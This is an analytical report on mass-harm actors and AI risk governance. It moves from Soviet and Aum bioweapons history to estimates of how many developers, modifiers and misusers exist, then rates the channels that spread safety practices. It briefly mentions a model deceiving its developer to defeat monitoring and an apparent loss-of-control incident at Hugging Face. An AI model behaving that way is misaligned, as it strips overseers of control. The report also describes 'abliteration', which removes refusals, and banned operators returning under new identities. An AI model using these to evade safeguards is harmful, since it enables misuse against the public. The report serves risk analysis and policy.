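The Soviet Union created Biopreparat in the early 1970s, soon after signing the treaty that bans biological weapons. Officially it was a civilian organisation that made medicines and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, moved to the United States in 1992 and described the programme in his book *Biohazard* (1999). By his account, Biopreparat employed over 30,000 people at its peak, and the whole Soviet programme, including military laboratories, employed about 60,000.

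Biopreparat's managers gave staff different cover stories depending on their security clearance, so most scientists thought their work was basic or defensive. These stories also helped the large organisation keep its purpose secret for about fifteen years. Western governments learned its true scale mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes and defected in 1989.

The best-known accident happened in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. The laboratory belonged to the Soviet military, not to Biopreparat, but both worked for the same weapons programme. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but Matthew Meselson and colleagues found in the 1990s that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Alibek, who was not there, heard that one shift had removed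 a filter and the next had started work without knowing.

Biopreparat also had accidents. Nikolai Ustinov, a scientist at its virus institute in Siberia, died in 1988 after accidentally infecting himself with Marburg virus, a relative of Ebola.

Anthrax rarely spreads from person to person, which limited the death toll at Sverdlovsk. The Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which does spread between people. If that virus had escaped, it could have killed people in many countries, including the Soviet Union, whatever its government intended.

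### The apocalyptic residual

The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the best-known theory of what happens when people like Asahara get easier weapons. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), imagines that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality a bomb requires material that is very hard to produce, but nobody knew that before doing the physics. His argument has five steps:

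1. Research keeps producing new technologies, and nobody can un-invent them.
2. One of them may let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction.
3. People's motives vary so much that a few would use it even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these people the "apocalyptic residual".
4. Police cannot reliably stop every such person in advance, and governments cannot reliably act together.
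5. Civilisation would therefore almost certainly suffer devastation, unless policing or global government became far stronger than it is now.

Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a halving of the world economy for more than a decade. A technology could cause this without being very easy to use if one attack would do enormous damage. If each attack does less, many people must be able to carry one out. He considers it an open question whether such a technology exists.

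People in the residual have quite different motives. In a 2021 essay for the magazine Aeon, which Mind Matters (2021) quotes, Bostrom and Matthew van der Merwe list ideological hatred, nihilism, revenge, extortion and delusion.

Aum's failures don't refute this argument, because it concerns a technology that is easy to use, and biological weapons were not easy for Aum. The argument's weakest step is the second, that such a technology will appear. Bostrom gives reasons to worry that it will, but the thought experiment can't show how likely it is.

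### Torres's classification

Émile Torres, a philosopher who has written widely on human extinction, objected that researchers had studied dangerous technologies in detail while neglecting the people who might use them. Torres reasons that a weapon causes a catastrophe only when someone uses it, by "error or terror". As weapons become easier to get, governments can no longer control everyone who might have one, so it matters more what those people want. Torres therefore asks who would destroy humanity if they could do it by pressing a button, and identifies four types:

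| Type | Why they might press the button | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Apocalyptic terrorists | They believe that mass destruction serves a divine plan | Aum Shinrikyo |
| Misguided moral actors | They think ending all life is the only way to end suffering | Extreme negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering |
| Ecoterrorists | They regard humanity as a disease of the planet | The Gaia Liberation Front, which called for human extinction |
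| Idiosyncratic actors | They have private grievances or hatreds | Eric Harris, one of the Columbine school killers, who wrote of wanting to kill everyone |

The types call for different responses. Police can watch or infiltrate a cult, but a lone killer may tell nobody about the plan. A philosopher who argues that extinction would be good may not intend to hurt anyone, so treating the belief itself as a threat would put many harmless people under suspicion.

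A drawback of the button test is that it leaves out the years of tedious, dangerous work that stop most people who might want to cause such a disaster. Someone who would press a button in a rage might not spend five years in a laboratory, and Harris's plans went no further than guns and homemade bombs. Even Aum fits the test imperfectly, because Asahara expected his followers to survive and might have refused to press a button that killed them too.

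### How rare and how competent such people are

In *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program*, Rosenau (2001) found that only Aum had tried to kill on a large scale with biological agents. Most terrorists have political aims that mass death would not serve, and guns and bombs are easier to get. Al-Qaeda did want to kill thousands of people and took an interest in biological weapons, but it carried out its deadliest attack by hijacking airliners.

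Officials have often feared more than this record supports. In *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), Leitenberg calls the scenarios that American agencies rehearsed between 1998 and 2005 "very highly exaggerated to hysterical". His criticism is a good reason not to assume that terrorists can do whatever a government laboratory can, but it is much weaker evidence about what they could do with technology that appeared later.

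People who want mass death may also seldom have the skill to cause it. People who can run a laboratory usually have careers and families to lose. A leader who believes in an imminent apocalypse may judge evidence poorly. Aum's members, for example, searched the papers of the inventor Nikola Tesla for earthquake machines. But these are only tendencies, and Aum still recruited capable scientists, whose chemists made a working weapon.

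The anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States, are a counterexample. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, an anthrax specialist at an army laboratory, had sent them. He died before a trial, and a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, one expert with legitimate access killed people with anthrax, which Aum had failed to do with millions of dollars. He probably did not want mass death, so the case shows the danger of a skilled insider more than it adds an example of someone seeking mass harm.

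In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković replies to Bostrom differently, arguing that experiences turn people into would-be destroyers, so a society can shrink the residual as well as police it. He blames totalitarian governments and ideologies for a significant share of it, and recommends resisting them and deradicalising their followers. His main example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites aliens to invade after Red Guards kill her father. A novel can't show how common this path is. Asahara grew up in a democracy, although the cult he built was close to totalitarian. Ćirković is right that prevention deserves attention, but it could not reduce the number of such people to zero, and a few are enough for Bostrom's argument to hold.

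### Motive without means, and means without motive

Aum wanted mass death, but its laboratory was crude and its chief biologist had the wrong training. Biopreparat had thousands of specialists and the support of a superpower, but the Soviet government wanted weapons for a possible war. A deliberate catastrophe requires both motive and means, and each programme lacked one of them. An accidental catastrophe requires only the means, so the Soviet programme probably came closer than Aum to killing millions of people.

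The means to build weapons can also move between organisations. In 1994 Aum tried and failed to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers. The Soviet collapse had left many weapons scientists poor or unemployed, and Western governments paid some of them to do civilian research. A state that builds up dangerous skills for its own purposes can therefore end up supplying them to people whose aims it would abhor.

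Both organisations relied on workers who did not know what they were helping to make. About a dozen members of Aum's inner circle carried out its attacks, while ordinary members staffed its weapons facilities, many probably without knowing what the facilities were for. A programme intended to cause mass death therefore does not need thousands of people who share that aim.

Money and staff did not guarantee success either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, argues that management, working conditions and team organisation held back the large American and Soviet programmes as well as Aum. In an interview with Hear This Idea (*Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*), she criticises analysts for judging the threat mainly by who can buy the equipment, as they do with nuclear weapons. Biological equipment is widely available because hospitals and drug companies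 use it too, but using it well takes skills that people mostly learn from one another.

### What cheap expertise would change

AI could plausibly have helped with Aum's most obvious weakness, its lack of a bacteriologist. The extent of that help would depend on how much of the missing knowledge can be written down. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) asks whether AI lowers the barrier of practical skill, the small decisions and corrections that published methods leave out.

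The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research review by an international panel of experts, reports that one leading model did better than 94% of specialists at troubleshooting virology experiments. In 2025, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that new models would help novices make biological weapons. But the review finds it very uncertain how much such results increase the danger in practice.

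In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial to test whether AI helps novices with practical laboratory work. It gave 153 novices harmless laboratory tasks and let about half of them use AI models as well as the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the others. Active Site estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data were consistent with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling.

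The trial suggests that practical skill was still a serious barrier for novices in 2025, although models have improved greatly since then. It is also less informative about people like Endo. A trained virologist already knows how to work in a laboratory and may need only the specialist advice that AI is good at giving, so AI could help people with some training more than it helps beginners.

AI would help less with bad management. Asahara's subordinates flattered him, and the cult ignored its own failed test on mice, so accurate advice from a model might have changed nothing. But a person working alone with AI agents would have no rivals and no followers who might inform the police. That makes Torres's idiosyncratic actors more worrying than they were in the 1990s, though they would still need materials and a place to work.

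A slow project also gives the authorities more chances to notice it. Danzig and colleagues estimated that terrorists need days to make a conventional bomb, weeks for a chemical weapon and months for a biological one. If AI shortened those months, there would be less time for neighbours to complain or for police to make a chance arrest. But someone who consults a commercial model leaves a record that the company can examine. Aum's scientists left no such record when they read a textbook, and neither would someone running an open-weight model on a private computer.

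A state as large as the Soviet Union has less need for expertise from AI. Specialists already ran the Sverdlovsk laboratory, and better scientific advice would not necessarily have prevented a mistake between shifts. But AI could let a government run a secret programme with far fewer people, leaving fewer who might reveal it, as Pasechnik and later Alibek did after working inside Biopreparat.

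## How many actors of each kind there are

Nobody has published a count of careless and hostile AI developers sorted by motive. Researchers have counted related groups, such as companies that train large models and accounts that publish altered ones. Their totals range from five to several million, so the answer depends on whether one counts frontier developers, developers less than a year behind them, people who modify released models, or users.

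### Builders at the frontier

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing power used by five top developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts six companies in the top tier as of March 2026, based on a public ranking in which people vote for the better of two models' answers. Anthropic led with 1,503 points, followed by xAI, Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which had 1,424. The two lists include seven companies in total, four of which appear on both.

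Votes set a low bar for counting a company as at the frontier. A 79-point lead on this scale means voters prefer the leader about 61% of the time, since 1/(1 + 10^(−79/400)) ≈ 0.61. People asking everyday questions may hardly notice a gap that matters a lot in hacking or science, where CAISI's tests put DeepSeek about eight months behind. Alibaba and DeepSeek therefore fit better at the next level down, which leaves about five companies at the frontier.

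In a wider search, Epoch AI looked for every publicly known model trained with at least 10²⁵ calculations, the threshold in European law. The researchers reviewed releases from companies with enough hardware, then checked leaderboards for strong models from lesser-known laboratories. Where developers disclosed enough, the researchers could calculate the total directly. A common rule is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of word fragments in the training data, then by six. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. For more secretive developers, the researchers estimated the total from test scores. When they tried this method on models with known totals, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

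By mid-2025, Epoch AI had found 33 such models from 12 developers and could not rule out 22 more. The list includes Inflection, which lost most of its staff to Microsoft in 2024, and leaves out DeepSeek and Alibaba, which built strong models with less computing power. The threshold is also now far below the frontier, since the largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 times as much computing power.

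In May 2025, Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. At the mid-2025 ratio of almost three models per developer, 30 models would mean about 11 developers. The number could be smaller, because Stanford HAI finds the most capable systems are increasingly concentrated in a few organisations.

### Builders with a safety framework

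METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, listed 12 companies with published safety frameworks in *Frontier AI Safety Policies* as of December 2025. Six others had promised a framework after the Seoul summit but not published one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses 12 frameworks against 65 criteria. The three counts probably rely on the same documents, so their agreement adds little confidence.

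Only six of METR's 12 companies also appear among Epoch AI's 12 developers of large models. Epoch AI's other six developers, Aramco, ByteDance, Huawei, Inflection, Mistral and Z.ai, had no framework on METR's list. Some companies with frameworks, such as Cohere and the coding start-up Magic, had no model on Epoch AI's list. The number of frameworks is therefore a poor measure of the number of careful frontier developers, even if every company follows its own.

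### Builders less than a year behind

No organisation publishes a count at this level, but counting named companies gives roughly five. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot all have measured lags of under a year. Alibaba and Mistral probably belong in this group too, based on Alibaba's place in the voting and Mistral's recent results.

theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* names MiniMax and Xiaomi alongside Moonshot and Z.ai as companies that concentrate on very large open-weight models, and describes Tencent as building a broader family. ByteDance, Baidu and Nvidia are also plausible candidates. Hugging Face (2026) lists five companies that South Korea's government chose as national champions to build competitive models: LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, NC AI and Upstage. Including all of these brings the total to 16.

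The upper figure is much less certain than the lower one. A model with a trillion parameters can still perform badly, and a company that a government chooses as its champion may not achieve what the government hopes. A range of 5 to 20 allows for some of these companies falling short and for others that the list omits.

### People who modify released models

theCUBE Research reports that the number of public models on Hugging Face grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. About 85.6% had fewer than 200 downloads, while 1.5% accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. Most of these models therefore reach hardly anyone, at least through Hugging Face.

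At least three studies have counted models whose safeguards someone deliberately removed. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies published between January 2024 and early March 2026. Together they make up roughly one in 200 models on the site. At least 1,055 accounts produced the originals, and at least 1,011 accounts published repackaged copies. Because 24% of the accounts that produced originals also published repackaged copies, the total is about 1,800 accounts.

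The number of producers grew from roughly 640 to 1,055 after November 2025, and the number of originals they released rose from about 89 a month to about 338. But 61% of producers published only one original.

Lin and colleagues' *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) used a different method and found 11,598 models. The researchers built a classifier from models whose status they knew, then applied it to the rest. Their total is almost the same as the 11,635 originals and copies that 10a Labs found, but the match is partly luck. 10a Labs covered about seven more months, some of them very busy, so Lin and colleagues' method would probably have given a higher total for the same period. Sokhansanj (2025), whose work 10a Labs cites, profiled 8,608 such models on Hugging Face.

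Modifiers who weaken safeguards by accident are harder to count because they don't know they have done it. Hugging Face's August count, as reported by Constellation Research, was 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. The accounts in the 10a Labs study averaged between six and seven models each. At that ratio, about 36,000 accounts would have made these 233,954 derivatives. Many of those accounts only compressed a model or trained it carefully, so the number that damaged safeguards could be far lower. Testing whether a random sample of derivatives still refuses harmful requests would give a much better estimate.

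### Users who do harm or take too few precautions

Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week, but they found little systematic data on how common criminal misuse is. Anthropic's 832 banned accounts are a rough minimum for one company and one type of crime. If one in 100,000 weekly users used AI for crime, there would be 7,000 such people, or 70,000 if one in 10,000 did. The true fraction is unknown, so any estimate from about 1,000 to 100,000 people is defensible.

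10a Labs also found 1,643 public applications that use or recommend models without safeguards, and classified 411 as explicitly malicious. The other 1,232 could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. These are counts of applications, and a single application may have thousands of users or none.

There are probably at least as many careless users without criminal aims. Security companies found between about 20,000 and 135,000 exposed OpenClaw installations, and OpenClaw is one of many programs. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* cites over 5 million AI-related projects on GitHub in late 2025, up from a million in 2020. Nobody has checked how many of these projects give a model dangerous access to a user's computer.

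### State programmes

There appears to be no official or academic count of state AI programmes that could threaten other countries. The cases described earlier involve at least five governments: China, Russia, the United States, Israel and Mali. Microsoft and OpenAI also reported in February 2024 that groups linked to Iran and North Korea had used OpenAI's models, which brings the total to at least seven.

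The nearest official figure is for hacking. American intelligence leaders told the Senate in January 2017 that more than 30 countries were developing offensive cyber capabilities. A government with hackers has an obvious use for a cheap coding model, so 30 is a reasonable guess at how many use AI for hacking, though the figure is old and some of those countries may still use only human staff.

A frontier AI programme would be difficult to hide. Epoch AI tracks large data centres through satellite images and building permits, and estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A government could still take over a company's data centre or work inside one. A less advanced programme would be much easier to hide. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips, which would fit in an ordinary building on a military base.

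State ownership and support also complicate the count. The Saudi state owns most of Aramco, which has a model on Epoch AI's list, and the South Korean government supports its national champions. Neither shows that a company's aims conflict with other countries' safety, so the state row in the estimates below excludes these companies.

### The five kinds at four levels

High confidence means named lists leave little room for error. Medium means public evidence covers most likely cases, and low means the range is inferred from related figures.

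| Kind | Frontier builders | Builders less than a year behind | Modifiers | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-resourced | 0 (high) | 0–10 (low) | 1,000–40,000, no direct count (low) | Tens of thousands or more, no separate count (low) |
| Negligent | 1–2 (medium) | 3–12 (low) | Up to several thousand, no direct count (low) | Tens of thousands or more, no separate count (low) |
| Opposed | 0–1 (medium) | 0–2 (medium) | 500–1,800 (low) | Thousands or more, no direct count (low) |
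| Criminal | 0 (high) | 0 (medium) | 10–400, no direct count (low) | 1,000–100,000 (low) |
| State programme | 0–2, none known (medium) | 0–5, none known (low) | 1–30 (low) | 7–35 governments (low) |

The negligent frontier builder in the table is xAI, and there may be a second because Meta was graded D+. The upper estimate of 1,800 opposed modifiers includes every account that 10a Labs found. The lower estimate of 500 subtracts a rough number for researchers, criminals and people who wanted attention or money. The estimate for criminal modifiers assumes that there are no more of them than there are malicious applications, which is little better than a guess. Exposed OpenClaw installations belong to both under-resourced and negligent owners, but the split is unknown, so both rows have the same entry. Groups that want mass death are too rare to estimate in this way.

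The figures clearly support the expectation that criminals are far more common among users than at any other level, since even the lowest estimate for users exceeds the highest for modifiers. They only weakly support the expectation that under-resourced actors are the largest group of modifiers. This is probably true, because ordinary fine-tuning is much more common than deliberate removal of safeguards, but the ranges overlap. Under-resourced actors may be just as numerous among users as among modifiers.

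The only known frontier AI developers are a handful of well-funded companies. Governments are publicly known to buy and modify AI models, and to use them while hiding their identity, but any frontier programme of their own remains hypothetical.

### Errors that push the numbers up or down

Counts of banned accounts include only people whom companies looked for and caught. They miss criminals at companies with no investigators, as well as anyone running an open-weight model at home, who has no account to ban. Guru and colleagues found their 832 accounts through automated safeguards and human investigations, so their count leaves out criminals who evaded both. Counts can also overstate the number of people, because one actor can use many accounts or keys. Anthropic attributed 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba alone, and one fraudster used 73 Gemini keys.

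AI companies could estimate how many criminals they miss by comparing lists, much as biologists estimate fish populations by catching, marking and recatching fish. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one company identifies 800 criminals, another identifies 600, and 60 people are on both lists. The second company has found 60 of the first company's 800, or 7.5%. If it has found the same share of all criminals, its 600 are 7.5% of the total, which is 8,000. This assumes that the criminals one company catches are no easier for the other to catch than the rest. But clumsy criminals would be easier for both companies to catch, so the estimate would be too low.

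The search for altered models has a similar weakness. 10a Labs relied mainly on keywords, which find people who advertise that they removed a model's safeguards. Keywords would miss a gang that keeps its model private, or a business that damaged its model's safeguards by accident and describes the model as a customer-service assistant. The study also excluded other hosting sites, including the Chinese platform ModelScope. However, some of the 3,471 may be harmless, because an AI model did the sorting and nobody measured how often it was wrong.

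Some actors fit more than one row, so adding up a column would count them twice. xAI neglected catastrophic risk and also objected to some restrictions on principle, so it is counted in both the negligent and opposed rows. Mistral could be counted in either row at the next level. A freelance programmer who sells stolen access one month and works for an intelligence service the next is both a criminal and part of a state programme.

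## Which channels reach which kind

A diffusion channel is a route by which safety techniques, norms or requirements pass from one developer to others. A channel reaches an actor if the actor encounters it, it gives the actor a reason to respond, and the response lowers the risk of catastrophe. A ransomware gang can read a free security guide but has no reason to follow it. A company might respond to criticism by hiring a spokesperson, which doesn't lower the risk.

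A rule makes a developer safer only if it applies to that developer, the developer obeys it, and obeying makes a real difference. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule applies to half the developers in a group, 60% of those obey it, and obeying makes a real difference for half of those that obey. The rule then makes 15% of the group safer. If the most dangerous developer is among the other 85%, a weakest-link risk may hardly change.

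### Published research and free tools

The best-tested example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the method in 2017, partly to make AI do what people intend. Developers around the world later adopted it because it also made chatbots more useful. DeepSeek trained V4 Pro well enough to refuse harmful requests made plainly, but did not fix a known weakness that ordinary customers would never notice. Negligent developers therefore seem to adopt safety research mainly when it improves the product. Under-resourced developers may need less persuading, as OpenClaw's use of outside help suggests.

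Publication can also help people who want fewer safeguards. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that in each one, a single pattern of internal activity largely controlled whether the model refused. Suppressing that pattern made the models comply with harmful requests and did little damage to their other abilities. Developers need to know that refusals are this fragile, but modifiers used the finding to create "abliteration", a procedure that removes refusals and needs little compute.

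### Staff and professional norms

People take their habits with them when they change jobs, and companies copy practices that make a rival look responsible. Safety frameworks spread partly this way. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, which published its framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Government pressure also contributed, so it's hard to say how much the movement of staff mattered.

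The norm has since weakened at the same companies. Stuart Russell, a reviewer for the Future of Life Institute, says they once promised to release systems only with suitable safety measures and now plan to release them even if doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta gradually abandoned their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. Once one company drops a restriction, its competitors have less reason to keep theirs.

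Public rankings put some pressure on companies that care about their reputation. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, says the institute's safety index is already affecting internal discussions at AI companies. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-weight models and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is also risky. Rankings are unlikely to put the same pressure on Xanthorox's anonymous seller, who has no professional reputation to protect.

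### Voluntary commitments

The longest test of voluntary commitments began at the Seoul summit in May 2024. By METR's count, six companies that promised a safety framework there had not published one by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues note that most risk management was still voluntary in early 2026, although a few jurisdictions had begun to require some practices by law.

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a newer set of promises, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on September 29, 2026. Mark Zuckerberg drafted it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The heads of Microsoft and Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed to it, but their companies did not sign. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and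 Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that its text allows that its steps might later become law.

The original text had no deadlines. The companies agreed to these in December, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
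| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

The auditors have no fixed deadline, and there is no penalty for missing a date. Forming a safety team changes little at Anthropic. It could change more at SpaceX, because the Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. If SpaceX appoints qualified people who can delay a release, the accord will have reached a negligent developer. All six companies are American, so the accord does not cover DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot or Mistral.

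### Law

California, New York and Illinois have passed closely related laws on frontier AI, which the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine compares in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). All three define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. They put the heaviest duties on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, who must publish a safety framework. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵ calculations, and companies can use its code of practice to show that they comply.

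| Law | Takes effect | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
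| EU AI Act and code | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. National Law Review reports that large developers in California must also send the state a summary every three months of any catastrophic risks they find in models they use internally. New York has a similar rule. These rules are valuable because a loss of control could begin before a model is released, as OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face did.

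However, that attack might not count as a reportable incident. Under New York's definition, as described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a loss of control must cause death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to defeat monitoring can also qualify, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, so a near miss of the kind regulators most need to study could go unreported.

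The state laws don't cover many actors. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are exempt, including OpenClaw and most modifiers. By the rough estimate given earlier, Mistral trained Large 4 with about 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, a fifth of the states' threshold. DeepSeek's models up to mid-2025 used less than a tenth of the threshold. As training methods improve, more developers will be able to build dangerous models while staying below a fixed threshold. Because of the revenue test, a start-up that has raised billions of dollars but has few customers would owe the public only a short notice about each model.

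New York exempts universities doing academic research (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). All three states exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, so a careless military project would mostly fall outside these laws.

The EU's rules cover more companies. Signatories to the Commission's code include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and Meta refused to sign, but the AI Act binds both anyway. The Commission's first list of signatories, published in August 2025, included no Chinese companies. Developers who modify existing models mostly fall outside these rules too, because the Commission's guidelines treat them as a model's provider only if their changes take more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original.

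The penalties differ even more than the thresholds. SpaceX's AI segment lost $1 million roughly every 80 minutes in 2025, so the states' fines are trivial to it. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, a European fine of 3% would be $600 million. Before the Californian law passed, its sponsors weakened it to meet opponents' concerns. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, according to the California Assembly. Illinois has since required yearly audits. The state laws may not last, because Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge those he considers too burdensome.

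### Customers and insurers

Customers can reward precautions whose results they can see. xAI's refusals in biology improved as it pursued business customers, though other changes at the company may explain this. Few customers can judge how well a laboratory contains an unreleased model, and some want weaker safeguards. According to Anthropic, the operator of the chikungunya researchers' platform switched to more permissive models because its customers disliked Claude's refusals.

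Insurers can demand precautions as a condition of cover. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many cyber insurers began requiring businesses to use multi-factor authentication, which adds a second proof of identity at login. Insurers could likewise require companies that deploy AI agents to restrict what the agents can access. This approach suits frequent losses that insurers can price from experience. A catastrophe that killed millions would cost far more than any insurer could pay and would bankrupt the developer responsible, so neither has to plan for the full cost.

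### Companies that control access

A ban needs no cooperation from the user, so access control is the main channel for reaching criminals and foreign states. But banned users can return quickly, as Anthropic has found. The chikungunya platform's operator was back within days, even though Anthropic had also helped take down its relay networks, and within weeks was developing the platform through ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities. By Anthropic's account, Alibaba had two main pools of fake accounts and moved its traffic to the second when Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts in the first.

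Bans still help, and they work best alongside fast detection and checks on new accounts. Suppose a company takes 30 days to notice an operator, who then needs 3 days to return. The operator has access for 30 days out of every 33, or 91% of the time. Access would fall to 50% if the company took only 3 days to notice, or if identity checks made returning take 30 days. Restricting who gets the strongest models can work even better. The criminal who hoped to reach an unreleased Claude model tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed.

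Companies that control computing power can limit builders, because a leading model needs a large data centre. For example, American export rules restricted DeepSeek's access to chips, and its founder named the embargo as the company's main problem. The rules slowed DeepSeek but did not make it more careful. Such rules matter much less for modifiers and users, who need only a few chips or a rented machine for a few hours. Cloud companies could check who rents a very large cluster and why, but these checks would not cover a government that uses its own data centre.

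Websites that host model files can also delete models that their makers advertise as refusing nothing. Casual users would then find these models harder to get, though anyone who already had a copy could upload it elsewhere.

### Agreements between governments

A treaty could bind state programmes, which companies and courts can't reliably control. The best-tested examples are arms control treaties. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from each side watching the other. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of building a banned missile. The Soviet Union also built up Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme, despite signing a ban on such weapons. A finished AI model is harder to count than a missile, because it is a file that anyone can copy.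 The data centres that train the largest models are visible from space, so inspectors would do better to watch those.

Contacts between the United States and China have done little to restrain AI laboratories. Officials held a first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Contact between the two countries' leaders continued in September 2026 with a state dinner for Xi. Zuckerberg got the idea for the White House Accord from a conversation with the Speaker of the House at that dinner, according to Stan, but the accord covers no Chinese company.

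China could also act alone. On October 16, 2026, it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, partly to prevent misuse, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft would restrict deploying certain models abroad, but it does not cover access through websites and apps, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. It also exempts technology that is already public, so it would not affect the copies of Kimi or DeepSeek models already in circulation. It could affect future releases if officials required a test for dangerous abilities before granting a licence.

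### Ratings for each kind

In this table, "strong" means that a documented case meets all three conditions for reach. "Partial" means that actors respond but the benefit is limited or doubtful. "Weak" means that the channel seldom affects actors or gives them little reason to respond. "None" means that the channel has no apparent way to affect them, and "harmful" means that it can increase the danger. Ratings marked "inferred" are based on reasoning and have not been directly tested.

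| Channel | Under-resourced | Negligent | Opposed | Criminal | State programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research and free tools | Strong: OpenClaw's repairs | Partial: DeepSeek's refusal training | Harmful: Arditi and colleagues | Harmful: inferred from the same method | Partial: inferred |
| Staff and norms | Partial: OpenClaw's security adviser | Weak: xAI's departures | Weak: Mistral's reply in Axios | None: inferred | Weak: Pasechnik exposed Biopreparat late |
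| Voluntary commitments | Weak: inferred | Partial: frameworks reviewed by the Future of Life Institute | Weak: Mistral's missing framework | None: inferred | None: Stan lists only companies |
| Law | Weak: exemptions in Davis Wright Tremaine | Partial: xAI's frameworks | Partial: Mistral and the EU code | Weak: ShinyHunters | Weak: federal exclusion in Davis Wright Tremaine |
| Customers and insurers | Partial: OpenClaw's corporate customers | Partial: xAI's biology refusals | Partial: Mistral's security work | None: inferred | Weak: the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic |
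| Access control | Weak: inferred | Weak: DeepSeek's chips | Weak: Nous altered models already released | Partial: Google's bans on Xanthorox | Partial: bird flu case in Anthropic |
| Government agreements | Weak: inferred | Partial: inferred from Beijing's power over DeepSeek | Weak: inferred | Weak: inferred | Partial: the missile treaty |

The "strong" rating for OpenClaw is about security flaws that could expose many computers at once, because the project has never come close to causing a catastrophe. Mass-harm groups are like criminals here, except that losing money or customers would not deter them.

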